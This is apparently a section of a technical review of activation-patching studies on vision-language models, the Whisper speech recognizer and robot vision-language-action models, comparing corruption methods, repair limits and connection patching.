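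For the corrupted run, they multiplied all 577 vectors from the image encoder by random noise. They then restored the state at one token and one layer at a time, first in the question encoder and then in the answer decoder. They patched nothing inside the image encoder because they applied the noise to its output.

On average over 200 questions, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three layers of the decoder had much effect. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may process the picture and the question separately until the end, or that the last layers may override what earlier layers contributed.

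The architecture partly supports the second explanation. After a researcher restores a state in an early layer of the question encoder, the later layers still receive the noisy image vectors through their own cross-attention. The noise therefore bypasses every site except those at the very end. The same problem occurs in Stable Diffusion when a researcher restores a single cross-attention layer while the other 15 still receive a noisy caption.

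### Ways to corrupt a picture

The original causal trace added noise only to the subject of the sentence, but the BLIP trace added it to the whole image, which removed the colour in question along with the objects, the background and any sign of a scene. A restored state could raise the probability of the right answer by bringing back any of these. Adding noise only to the vectors at the object's position would not be a clean solution, because the encoder has already passed information about the object to other positions.

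The noise was also extreme. Palit and colleagues drew it from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5, which gives a negative factor about 42% of the time. Average recovery mostly fell as they increased the noise, though not steadily, and was negative at some settings.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) replaces the noise with a second photograph. Its method, NOTICE, uses pairs of images that differ in one labelled property, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. The model has to choose between "puppy" and "goat", and the researchers patch states from the puppy run into the goat run. To corrupt the text, they replace both answer options with wrong ones that have the same number of tokens.

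Golovanevsky and colleagues tested BLIP and LLaVA-1.5. With image pairs, the MLP blocks with large effects were in the early and middle layers. With Gaussian noise, only the last layer stood out, as in the earlier study. The late peak in BLIP therefore depends at least partly on the type of corruption. The bypass through cross-attention cannot fully explain the peak, because the later layers still received the wrong picture with image pairs. Golovanevsky and colleagues also cite the importance of middle-layer MLP blocks in language models as support for their method, but this argument is weak because it assumes that the two kinds of model work alike.

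Two photographs with matching labels can still differ in many ways, such as the lighting, the animal's pose and the shade of the grass. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) raise this objection in *V-SEAM* and edit one region of the original picture rather than using a second photograph. Their procedure has five steps.

1. A language model, GPT-4o, changes one element of the question, for example "red" to "green". The researchers check the result by hand.
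2. A segmentation tool cuts out the region that the question is about.
3. An image-editing tool repaints that region to match the new question.
4. The researchers inspect the pictures and discard about 10%, because the edit failed or spilled over into other parts of the image.
5. They keep only cases in which the model answers correctly on the original picture and wrongly on the edited one.

In LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, restoring image tokens had most of its effect in layers 0–5, while restoring the question's tokens had more effect after layer 15. Information about objects moved into the text earlier than information about attributes and relations. The questions all had two possible answers, so the layers could differ for counting or multi-step reasoning. The last filter also selects pictures on which the edit changed the answer, so the average effects are weak evidence about pictures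 on which it did not.

*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) avoids the need for a second picture by replacing image tokens with the average token over a large set of photographs. This removes whatever is specific to the picture and stays closer to normal inputs than strong noise does. Because it removes all of an object's properties at once, it can't show which one mattered.

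Liu and colleagues still used noise, adding it to every image token at three standard deviations, which was enough to reduce accuracy to chance. The task was to determine whether an object was in a picture, and the correct answer in the sampled cases was "no". They sorted attention and MLP blocks into two groups, according to whether restoring a block helped more when the model had answered correctly or when it had wrongly reported the object.

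Restoring a whole group together produced, on average, 32% of the sum of the effects of restoring its members individually, with a range of 7% to 69%. Separability fails here, in the opposite direction from GPT-2 XL, where groups of MLP layers had a larger effect than the sum of their members' effects. The blocks in these models apparently carry overlapping information.

Blocks in the first group raised the score of the right answer when the model had been correct and lowered it when the model had been wrong. The method would produce this reversal anyway, because any block that restores the clean run's behaviour moves the output towards the clean run's answer, even if that answer is wrong. That calls for caution in treating the reversal as a discovery about hallucination, as Liu and colleagues do.

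### Repairing answers on degraded photographs

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) followed the effect of patching through all three modules. They degraded photographs with blur, noise, low light, JPEG compression or lower resolution, and selected those on which a model answered correctly before the degradation and wrongly after it. They then ran the model on the degraded version, restored some image tokens to their clean values, and checked whether the right answer came back. The main test set, MMBench, has 591 multiple-choice questions on 149 images.

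Blurring an image is a milder corruption than adding random noise to embeddings, because blurred photographs may have appeared in the model's training data. The clean and blurred versions also have the same number of tokens.

The first experiment measured how many tokens have to be restored. The researchers ranked the tokens by attribution patching, using the log-probability of the answer the model gave on the clean picture as the output measure. They restored the highest-ranked tokens first and recorded how many it took to recover half as many answers as restoring every token did. For comparison, they also restored tokens in ten random orders.

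| Model | In the encoder, ranked | In the encoder, random | After the connector, ranked | After the connector, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.6 | 126.5 | 11.2 | 126.5 |
| Qwen2-VL | 12.2 | 150.6 | 3.6 | 27.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 13.4 | 199.9 | 3.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.6 | 89.4 | 5.4 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 4 | no encoder | no encoder | 22.2 | 53.1 |

In the encoder, 12 to 23 ranked tokens were enough, while random orders required four to fifteen times as many. For both Qwen models, ranking the encoder's tokens by gradient size alone required fewer tokens than ranking them by attribution. The figures for Gemma come from the first place in its language model where restoration worked well.

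In the three models that merge four patches into one token, the number of important positions fell by a factor of 3.4 to 4.2 across the connector. The important patches therefore probably lie next to each other, since scattered patches would each end up in a different merged token and the number would hardly fall. Part of the drop may have another cause, because the number also fell slightly in LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't merge patches.

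In terms of the seven assumptions, the corruption in these experiments is deliberately incomplete. The other tokens still come from a recognizable photograph, so the restored ones only have to add enough information to change the model's answer. The results therefore don't show that a dozen tokens contain all the information the model needs about the picture.

### The layer where restoring the picture stops working

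In a second experiment, Bhutani and colleagues restored all the image tokens at once, at one layer of the language model at a time. They did this in seven models, using blur, noise and low light at strengths chosen to lower accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Let R(ℓ) be the share of answers that return when the patch is at layer ℓ, and R(in) the share when it is at the connector's input. The repair limit is the first layer at which

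R(ℓ) / R(in) < 0.5

At the first layer tested, restoring the image tokens recovered 92–100% of the answers, and restoring the text tokens after the image recovered 1–3%. At the last layer tested, restoring the image tokens recovered 0–2%, and restoring the text tokens recovered 99–100%. Between these layers, the information needed for the answer moved from the image positions to the text positions.

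The table gives the layer at which text restoration reaches half its possible effect, the repair limit, and the result of a third test that uses a grey image. The decimals come from interpolating between layers.

| Model | Image tokens | Layers | Text restoration reaches half | Repair limit | Grey-image test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 | 32 | 8.71 | 10.03 | 9.25 |
| Qwen2-VL | 132 (median) | 28 | 12.33 | 14.09 | 10.78 |
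| InternVL3.5 | 256 | 36 | 14.10 | 17.38 | 14.44 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70 (median) | 32 | 9.57 | 12.95 | 9.14 |
| Gemma 4 | 280 | 48 | 22.04 | 26.39 | 21.00 |
| Idefics3 | 169 | 32 | 8.57 | 10.56 | 7.68 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 81 | 40 | 13.13 | 15.60 | 11.29 |

The limit depended much more on the model than on the kind of damage. Within each model, the limits for blur, noise and low light were at most 1.44 layers apart on MMBench. Six of the models had similar limits on GQA, a second set of questions, but Gemma's limit was about 26 on MMBench and 22 on GQA.

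A researcher who has a clean original can always find the limit by trying every layer. For cases without one, Bhutani and colleagues looked for a way to predict it from clean pictures alone. They ran a model on an undamaged picture and, at layer ℓ, replaced all the image tokens with those from a plain grey image of the same size. If ρ(ℓ) is the share of right answers that survive, then

B(ℓ) = (ρ(ℓ) − ρ(0)) / (1 − ρ(0))

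is the share that survives among the answers that needed the picture in the first place. The subtraction matters because some questions are easy to guess. LLaVA-1.5 kept 36% of its right answers on MMBench even when it saw only grey from the start. The test result is the first layer at which B reaches 0.5.

Image restoration generally stops working a few layers after that point. To predict where it stops in one model, the researchers averaged this lag, as a fraction of model depth, over the other six models and added it to the remaining model's grey-image result. The predictions were off by an average of 1.53 layers, compared with 3.65 for a baseline that assumed restoration stops at the same relative depth in every model.

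The prediction beat the baseline for all seven models, but it depends on correcting for the lag. Without that correction, the error was 3.32 layers, hardly better than the baseline. The lag varied from 0.27 layers in LLaVA-1.5 to 7.59 in Gemma, and these two models had the largest errors, 3.0 and 3.8 layers. On GQA, the advantage disappeared when the researchers set the threshold at 0.25 instead of 0.5 (4.01 layers against 3.86). Based on only seven models, the method looks useful for choosing which layers to examine, but less reliable for identifying a single layer.

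Two further tests checked whether the limit depends on having perfect clean states to copy. In the first, Restormer, an image-restoration program, cleaned up noisy photographs without access to the originals. Feeding its output to LLaVA-1.5 repaired 56.5% of the answers that clean states could repair. Patching in the states from the cleaned-up picture repaired 39.1% at layer 8, before the limit, and none at layer 12, after it. The second test used photographs actually taken in the dark, which have no clean version, so only a variant of the grey-image test was possible. It gave results more than two layers earlier than on the clean benchmark pictures, so the limits for artificial damage may not hold for every bad photograph.

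### Damaging the picture and restoring the text are one experiment

Bhutani and colleagues show that noising the image tokens and denoising the text tokens are the same intervention, so they are not two separate checks on where the information is. The sequence after layer ℓ consists of three blocks: a prefix P before the image, the image tokens I, and the text tokens T that follow. Because a token can attend only to earlier ones, P is identical in the clean run (c) and the degraded run (d).

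- Noising the image: start from the clean run [P, I_c, T_c] and replace I_c with I_d. The result is [P, I_d, T_c].
- Restoring the text: start from the degraded run [P, I_d, T_d] and replace T_d with T_c. The result is [P, I_d, T_c].

The remaining layers receive the same input in both cases, so the answer is the same. Likewise, restoring the image and noising the text both produce [P, I_c, T_d]. The four experiments therefore give only two distinct results per layer. If a paper reports both that noising the image at layer 20 leaves the answer intact and that restoring the text at layer 20 recovers it, those are the same result.

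The two hybrids give different information. For 1.3 to 4.4 layers between the text crossing and the repair limit, either block alone is enough to produce the right answer. In Gemma, a researcher who only damaged the picture would conclude that the image tokens stopped mattering at layer 22, although restoring them still repaired at least half of the answers up to layer 26.

The identity holds only if the patches replace complete states at all the positions in a block. If the model also feeds image vectors into later layers by another route, as cross-attention does, the experimenter has to swap those too. The identity is exact only for the first token the model generates, because later tokens also pass through the layers below ℓ, where the image and text states differ between the two experiments. Bhutani and colleagues scored a single answer letter, so this did not affect their results.

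The same algebra applies to the researchers' grey-image test. Putting grey image tokens into a clean run gives [P, I_grey, T_c], and so does restoring the text in a run on the grey image. The test measures the same kind of thing as the text crossing, namely the layer from which the text positions alone can supply the answer, although the researchers call it independent and it uses different pictures and no degraded photographs. The two values are within two layers of each other in all seven models, and they predict the repair limit about equally well, with errors of 1.53 and 1.46 layers.

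Results for text tokens are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layer was patched. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026), which used pairs such as a blue banana and a yellow one, patching only the text tokens changed 0–2% of the answers in nine models. The paper concludes that text tokens carry no causal information about the choice, but each model was patched at only one selected layer. In the repair study, text tokens had almost no effect in early layers and nearly the full effect in late ones, so the small percentage may be due to the layer rather than the role of the text.

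### Information that remains readable without being used

Many researchers look for information in a model by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes an internal state as input. Another tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer. Both show whether information is present, but later layers may not use it.

Bhutani and colleagues applied a probe and the logit lens in five models at layers where patching had stopped working. At the deepest layer they tested, restoring the image tokens repaired at most 1.2% of the answers. The probe on the image tokens of degraded pictures still reached 79–89% of its accuracy on clean ones, and the logit lens also kept most of its accuracy. The image tokens evidently still held information about the answer, but the information the model would use had already reached the text tokens.

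Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, makes a similar claim about wrong answers. Zhang asked three models whether an object was in a picture. In 68–91% of their errors, the logit lens ranked the right answer first in at least one middle layer. Patching those layers almost never corrected the error. It failed in all 50 attempts on LLaVA-1.5 and all 44 on Qwen2.5-VL, and it succeeded at most once in 50 attempts at any single site in InternVL3.

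This result is much weaker than it looks, because patching was likely to fail whether or not the middle layers matter. The patched states came from other pictures, which the model had answered correctly and for which the right answer was the opposite one. If the right answer is "yes" and the model says "no", the donor is a picture for which the model correctly says "no", so its state would push the model towards the answer it already gives.

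It is also doubtful that the readable signal reflects what the picture shows. When the model answered wrongly, the logit lens found the right answer in 95–100% of cases where it was "yes", but in fewer than 5% where it was "no". The same pattern would appear if the middle layers leaned towards "yes" regardless of the picture. The repair study, which copies states between runs on two versions of the same picture, is better evidence that a model can contain readable information it doesn't use.

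### Whether the important tokens lie on the object

The subject of a sentence has its own tokens, so a researcher might expect large effects in a picture at the patches that show the object. *Where To Look?* tests this inside the image encoder. It corrupts a picture, restores one token at one layer, and measures how much of the similarity between picture and description comes back. It then compares each token's effect with the overlap between its patch and a box around the object, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

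In CLIP, the correlation between effect and overlap was 0.062 over 100 samples. It ranged from −0.02 to 0.09 in five larger models with two kinds of corruption, and was near zero in a sixth, which had a single run. The paper concludes that a token can be causally important without belonging to the object, but describes the evidence from the larger models as preliminary.

One reason for caution is that the overlap measure gives a low score to a patch lying entirely inside a much larger box. If the box is 20 times the patch's size, the overlap is only 1/20, or 0.05. The paper's main example, which it presents as a mismatch, is a token with a large effect (0.718) and an overlap of 0.049. A patch in the middle of an object covering about 20 patches would have the same overlap. Pooling pictures with objects of different sizes would lower the correlation further. Other influential tokens in the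 example had no overlap, so the measure doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

The comparison also assumes that a token still represents the patch where it started. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that large encoders use the tokens of some patches with little content to store information about the whole picture, and that these tokens lose the details of their own patch. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) reports that position is mostly preserved until the last layer, which then mixes the tokens. A classifier given a single patch token from after that layer was right about 76% of the time on average, wherever the patch was. A late token over the sky may therefore carry information about the dog below it, and its effect would not show whether the model used the right part of the picture.

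Late mixing does not explain the whole result either. The correlation in CLIP was low in every layer and rose slightly towards the end, whereas mixing should make it higher in the early layers. Storage tokens, which have unusually long vectors, may not be the main cause in all models. Bhutani and colleagues found only a small overlap between the 16 tokens that repaired answers best and the 16 with the longest vectors.

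Experiments at the input of the language model suggest the opposite. Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the tokens covering an object with an average token. This made three models much worse at naming and locating the object than replacing the same number of random tokens did. *CircuitProbe* (2025) reports the same result for models that process video. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) uses the same replacement and random control to study questions about spatial relations.

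The two sets of results can both be right because one comes from removing tokens and the other from restoring them. Removing every token on an object removes most of the model's information about it. Restoring one token in an otherwise corrupted image may have little effect wherever the token lies, and the scores would not show the interaction effect among the object's tokens.

Where to patch also depends on the question. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with two coloured squares side by side. Swapping only the squares' tokens between runs did not reliably change the model's answer about their order, but swapping them together with the strips of background above and below did. The encoder had spread information about left and right over background tokens, where a search limited to the object would miss it.

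### Leaving the encoder out

Most patching studies of these models treat the encoder's output as given. For example, in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) encode each image once, store the result, and patch only the language model, mainly in Qwen3-VL-8B. This saves computing time and guarantees that every run starts from identical image vectors.

In their experiment, each picture is a row of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and the question asks for the letter inside a certain shape. The researchers ran the model on a source and a target with different pictures and questions, then copied one state from the source run into the target run. They chose the pairs so that each kind of content the state might carry would lead to a different letter. If the state held the source's finished answer, the target run would output the source's letter. If it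 held only a location, such as "third panel", the target run would output the letter in the third panel of its own picture.

At the last token before the answer, patches up to layer 20 changed almost nothing. Between layers 23 and 29, the target gave the letter at the source's location, and from layer 30 it copied the source's letter in at least 95% of cases. The model had determined the location before it retrieved the letter. This design avoids much of the uncertainty about abnormal states, because a patch that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce one particular letter out of five.

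The researchers also traced the location to 16 attention heads at the word for the shape. Patching these heads' outputs changed the answer to the predicted letter in 85.9% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for random heads from the same layers. When they gave a similar set of heads the source's image keys, the model searched the target's picture according to the source's layout in 83.1% of cases.

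The keys therefore carry information about which panel holds which shape, but patching inside the language model does not show whether the encoder or the first layers of the language model combined shape and position. Patching image tokens at the language model's input can distinguish these possibilities, as in the experiment with the squares. If the encoder is responsible, finding the layer involved requires patching the encoder itself.

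Caching also hides the encoder's failure to capture information. If the encoder never captured a small object, every state in the language model will lack it, and a trace will show only where the missing information would have mattered. A researcher needs patches on both sides of the connector to tell whether the encoder processed the picture badly or the language model used it badly. The same applies to robot models built on these systems.

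## Speech recognizers and robot controllers: modules joined by attention

Speech recognizers and robot controllers can join their modules through cross-attention, as Stable Diffusion does to feed the caption to its U-Net. One module attends to the other's vectors at several layers, and each of these layers is a separate connection. A researcher can replace what passes through one connection without changing the module that produced it, which amounts to path patching across an interface. The usual measures still apply to a speech recognizer because it outputs text. A robot controller outputs a movement, which has no natural score and changes what the robot's cameras show next.

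### Whisper's encoder and decoder

Whisper is a speech recognition model from OpenAI. Its encoder turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, each for a short stretch of sound, and its decoder writes the transcript one token at a time. The large-v3 version has 32 layers in each module and about 1.5 billion parameters. Every decoder layer has a self-attention block that reads the transcript so far, a cross-attention block that reads the encoder's final vectors, and a feedforward (MLP) block. All 32 cross-attention blocks receive the same encoder output, so information about the audio can bypass any one of them through the other 31.

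Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, patched Whisper and Qwen2-Audio, which places the output of the same encoder in front of a language model's text tokens. They replaced the outputs of attention blocks, feedforward blocks and single attention heads in both modules, using the formula

ã = (1 − α) a + α a_ref

Here, a is a component's output on the recording under study, and a_ref is its output on a reference recording. With α = 1, this is an ordinary patch, and smaller values mix the two outputs. In some tests, the researchers set the output to zero instead.

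The reference was either white noise or clean speech, and Glazer and colleagues describe no procedure for matching the two recordings in time. Whisper pads or cuts its input to 30 seconds, so the encoder has the same number of positions in both runs, but a position that holds a vowel in one recording may hold silence in the other. This matters when the reference is speech, but hardly matters when it is white noise, which is much the same throughout. An encoder position may also contain information from other moments. In the discussion of *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, its author reports that most attention heads in the smallest Whisper encoder attend only to nearby moments, while one or two in each layer attend to moments further away.

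The decoder is harder to align because its positions are transcript tokens, and a run stuck in a loop may be hundreds of tokens longer than the reference run. *Residual Stream Contrast* avoids this by giving the decoder the same finished transcript twice, once with the real audio and once with null audio, and comparing its internal states. If the states hardly differ, Whisper probably wrote the text without relying on the sound. On 325 test cases, a score based on this comparison detected hallucinated text with an AUROC of 0.948, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method doesn't patch any states, but a patching experiment could use the same forced transcript. That experiment would not show what Whisper would go on to write by itself.

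### Misheard words

Speech recognizers sometimes write a likely word instead of the one that was spoken. Glazer and colleagues produced 700 synthetic recordings with an unexpected word, such as "white lice" where the context suggests "white rice". Whisper output the likelier word in 153 of them and Qwen2-Audio in 251. The researchers then patched in states from white noise, one component at a time.

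| | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 153 | 251 |
| Corrected by some patch | 136 (88.9%) | 176 (70.1%) |
| Corrected in the encoder | 130 (85.0%) | 171 (68.1%) |
| Corrected in the decoder | 126 (82.4%) | 147 (58.6%) |

This is noising with an unusual aim, since the intact run gives the wrong answer and the corrupted state is meant to improve it. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already contains expectations about meaning that can override the sound. A linear probe on the last encoder layer supports part of this conclusion, as it could distinguish categories of spoken words, such as countries and clothing, with an average accuracy of 85.6%.

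The patching result is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages. The totals appear to count an error as corrected if any of the many patches worked. By that count, a patch in either module could correct at least 120 of Whisper's 153 errors, so the experiment doesn't establish where the errors begin. The two candidate words also sound nearly alike, so almost any disturbance might switch the model from one to the other. To test this, one could apply the same patches to sentences that Whisper transcribes correctly and count how many become wrong.

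### Repeated phrases

Whisper can also repeat a word far too many times. If a speaker says "hey" ten times, it may write the word hundreds of times. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to trigger this. They intervened on each of the decoder's 96 blocks, either patching in states from clean speech without repetition or setting the block's output to zero.

Only patching cross-attention had a measurable effect. Patching it in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and doing so in layer 18 stopped it in another 13%. Patching a single head in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. That figure doesn't match any whole number of the 102 recordings, so it may refer to a subset or to the amount of repetition.

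The researchers call the fault highly localized and note that this head is one of 640, but that number counts only the decoder's cross-attention heads. The whole model has 1,920 heads. Interventions at two different layers can each end many of the loops, so it is also hard to call either site the single source of the problem. A patch that ends a loop does not necessarily produce the right transcript, particularly when the new state comes from someone else's speech.

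Self-attention may still contribute to the loop despite the null result. Once the decoder has written the same phrase several times, all 32 self-attention blocks attend to it, so patching one leaves 31 others to continue the loop. Glazer and colleagues propose a different explanation, in which cross-attention starts the loop when it stops tracking the audio, and self-attention then sustains it. In a repetitive sequence they examined, layer 18's cross-attention output started large and shrank, while its self-attention output stayed large. Patching self-attention in many layers at once would help decide between the two explanations.

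Another of their experiments shows that an unfamiliar input can itself cause loops. They skipped the last encoder layers and passed vectors from an earlier layer directly to the decoder. With vectors from about layers 27 to 30, Whisper repeated itself in roughly 60% of samples. Qwen2-Audio produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever their language. The decoders had learned to use only the final layer's vectors, so these failures come from a mismatch between the decoders and the earlier layers' vectors. They show more about what a decoder defaults to when it can't interpret its input than about what the earlier encoder layers contain.

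### Text written from silence or noise

Whisper sometimes transcribes words from recordings that contain no speech. Glazer and colleagues studied this with probes rather than activation patching. In decoder layers 10 to 28, a linear probe distinguished speech from other sounds with 100% accuracy, although they had chosen noises that Whisper transcribes as coherent words. A second probe distinguished Whisper's perfect transcripts from its worst ones with 93.4% accuracy at layer 22. The corresponding accuracy for Qwen2-Audio on the same speech collection was only 70.2%.

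The decoder therefore contains the information that nobody is speaking but writes words anyway, and the probes don't show why. Methods for reducing these hallucinations intervene in several places. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) retrains three attention heads in every decoder layer on noise paired with empty transcripts. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) adds a vector to the encoder's residual stream. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) removes certain directions from decoder states when Whisper assigns a low probability to speech. As with edits to stored facts, a successful intervention at one of these places would not show that the fault originates there.

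### How a robot model turns a picture into a movement

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the apple" and outputs commands for a robot. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that almost all current ones start from a vision-language model, called the backbone. Some represent movements as tokens, which the backbone generates the same way it generates words. Others add a smaller action module, usually called an action expert, which outputs continuous numbers for the next several moments of movement. This group of commands is called an action chunk.

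Developers usually train the action module by flow matching or diffusion. In flow matching, they mix random noise x₀ with a demonstrated action chunk x₁ in a proportion t between 0 and 1, and the module learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration:

x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

loss = ‖v(x_t, t, o) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

Here v is the module's prediction and o is its input from the backbone. To produce a movement, the module starts from fresh noise and updates it over several steps using its own predictions.

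The models differ in what the action module reads.

| Model | What the action module receives |
|---|---|
| MolmoBot | the hidden states of all 36 backbone layers, through cross-attention |
| MolmoAct2 | the keys and values of the backbone layer at the same depth |
| π0.5 | the backbone's keys and values at each of 18 layers, through shared attention |
| GR00T N1.7 | one set of backbone vectors, through cross-attention in every second layer |

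According to *MolmoAct2* (2026), learned projections first convert the keys and values to the width that the action module needs. In the first three models, each connection comes from a different depth of the backbone. Patching the connections can therefore show how much the backbone has processed the picture and instruction before the action module uses them. In GR00T, as in Whisper, all connections carry the same vectors.

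### Patching the connections

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports such an experiment on MolmoBot, MolmoAct2 and π0.5. Its notation treats a movement as

a = A(s, C₁(x), …, C_M(x); ε)

where s is the state of the robot's joints, used directly in some designs, C_j(x) is what connection j carries for input x, and ε is the noise from which the action module starts. The researchers ran the model on two inputs, then replaced C_j in the original run with its value from the other one. The backbone's own computation stayed as it was.

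They photographed 13 pairs of household objects in two layouts, with the objects' positions swapped, and paired each scene with an instruction to pick up one object or the other. Suppose the original scene has an apple on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. The table shows where the arm should go after a patch, depending on what the connection carries.

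| Other run | If it carries the requested object | If it carries the layout | If it carries the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: objects exchanged, banana requested | right | right | left |
| B: same scene, banana requested | right | left | right |
| C: objects exchanged, apple requested | left | right | right |

To score the result, the researchers converted the predicted commands into a path τ and measured how far the patch moved it towards a reference path:

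E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_orig, τ_ref − τ_orig⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_orig‖²

The reference is the path the model produces in the original scene when asked for the other object. E is 0 if the patch doesn't move the path toward the reference and 1 if it moves it all the way there.

The effect, averaged over comparisons B and C, was concentrated in a narrow band of middle to late layers. In MolmoBot, patching only the connection from layer 24 gave an E above 0.5, and patching three neighbouring connections gave nearly 0.7. The highest values in π0.5 were above 0.35 for one connection and above 0.7 for three. In MolmoAct2 they were lower, at nearly 0.3 for one connection and just over 0.4 for three.

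In comparison A, E never exceeded 0.022 in size, as the location hypothesis predicts. But a connection that carried both the requested object and the layout would give the same result if the action module combined them. To try to rule this out, the researchers patched the picture tokens and text tokens separately inside the backbone. At the layers in the band, these patches also had almost no effect in A, which makes it unlikely that the picture tokens hold the layout while the text tokens hold the object's identity. However, if the text tokens hold both, patching all of them would still leave the arm's target unchanged in A, so the data do not fully establish that the backbone has already combined the two.

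In a further test, the researchers patched every connection except the strongest one or the strongest three. This moved the path much less than patching every connection would, but the effect was still appreciable. The band therefore has the largest influence, but other connections also contribute.

### Keeping three of 36 connections

If MolmoBot's action module needs only the band, a version without the other connections should still work. The researchers removed them and trained new versions, either starting from the vision-language model or adapting the released robot model for 50,000 steps. They ran each version on three simulated tasks, with the same 1,000 episodes per task. The table gives success rates in per cent. For the two placing tasks, an episode counts as a success if the robot reached the goal at any point.

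| Connections kept | Training | Pick up | Place in or on | Place next to | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 36 | released model | 62.0 | 57.4 | 21.2 | 46.9 |
| layers 23–25 | new | 57.7 | 59.2 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| layer 24 | new | 63.0 | 53.0 | 20.8 | 45.6 |
| layers 23–25 | adapted | 56.8 | 55.4 | 23.1 | 45.1 |
| layer 24 | adapted | 54.7 | 54.0 | 24.9 | 44.5 |
| layer 12 | adapted | 25.7 | 20.9 | 6.9 | 17.8 |

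The version with three connections nearly matched the released model on average, although it did worse at picking objects up and slightly better at placing them. It needed 33% less computation per action chunk, 7.96 trillion operations instead of 11.93 trillion. About half of the saving came from removing cross-attention. The rest came from stopping the backbone after layer 25, since the outputs of later layers are no longer used. This second saving would be the same if the model kept every connection up to layer 25, because it depends on where the last useful connection is.

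In π0.5, the same approach saved only about 5%, because the action module reads keys and values that the backbone has already computed. The researchers kept layers 14–16 and tested the result on a real robot, where it succeeded in 67 of 100 trials, compared with 64 for the full version. With so few trials, the test could miss a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

These results do not confirm the causal claim about the released models, because training can change the backbone so that the remaining connections carry whatever the action module needs. A retrained model may therefore work differently from the one the researchers patched. The test that left connections unpatched is more direct evidence about the released models, and it found influence outside the band.

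But redundancy doesn't fully explain the results, because layer 12 did far worse than layer 24 after the same adaptation. The patching experiment had correctly predicted that layer 24 would be more useful. Comparing against layer 12 is a weak test, though, because a model that keeps only this layer loses everything the backbone computes afterwards. Testing a version that kept only layer 30 would show whether the band is special or whether any sufficiently late layer will do. To test the claim about the released model, a researcher could replace the other 33 connections with average values, without retraining, and measure how often the robot still succeeds.

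### Changing the instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, patched inside the action modules of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten simulated tasks and changed only the instruction, in five ways:

- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
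- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
- naming an object that is not in the scene
- deleting the instruction

They restored clean states just after the attention block in each layer. They measured the output with the flow-matching loss, which compares the predicted direction with the direction towards the demonstrated movement. They first estimated all effects by attribution patching, then measured the effects exactly in some layers.

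The estimated effects were largest for reversed directions, especially in layer 1 of π0.5 and layers 3, 5 and 7 of GR00T. Naming an absent object had little more effect than using a synonym. The effects in GR00T rose and fell in step with its cross-attention layers, only every other one of which attends to the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link to architecture as a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways.

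The exact measurements supported this picture only for GR00T, where the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946. In π0.5 it was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimates in four layers were close to zero, while the exact effects were strongly negative. The claim that π0.5 reacts most strongly to directions in its earliest layers therefore relies on a method that failed this check. The accuracy of attribution patching can differ widely between two models, even with the same task and measure.

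The sign of the effects is also unclear. The paper defines an effect as the loss after the patch minus the loss before it, so restoring a useful state should give a negative number. Yet Wulff and Cangelosi treat the negative values in late layers as surprising and suggest that self-repair may cause them. If the plots follow the formula's sign convention, the positive values in early layers would mean that restoring the correct instruction made the prediction worse. Until the convention is clear, the size of an effect is safer to use than its direction.

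The early layers that Wulff and Cangelosi found in π0.5 are compatible with the band at layers 14–16, because the two studies replaced different things. Wulff and Cangelosi replaced the action module's own state, which later layers process, while the other study replaced what the backbone supplies. The studies also used differently trained versions of π0.5, so neither result can be used to test the other.

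### Choosing a number for a movement

For a movement, the researcher has to decide which differences count, and each of the measures in these studies ignores something.

Like the logit difference, E compares two chosen outcomes. If a patch lifts the arm ten centimetres and the two reference paths differ only from left to right, E stays at zero. The researchers therefore also measured the distance between the patched and original paths in all directions. The same layers stood out, so their main result doesn't depend on which measure they use.

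The flow-matching loss covers the whole action chunk but treats the demonstration as correct regardless of the instruction. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right" and the robot moves right, the loss goes up. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that they can show whether language influences the movement, but not whether the model interprets the language correctly.

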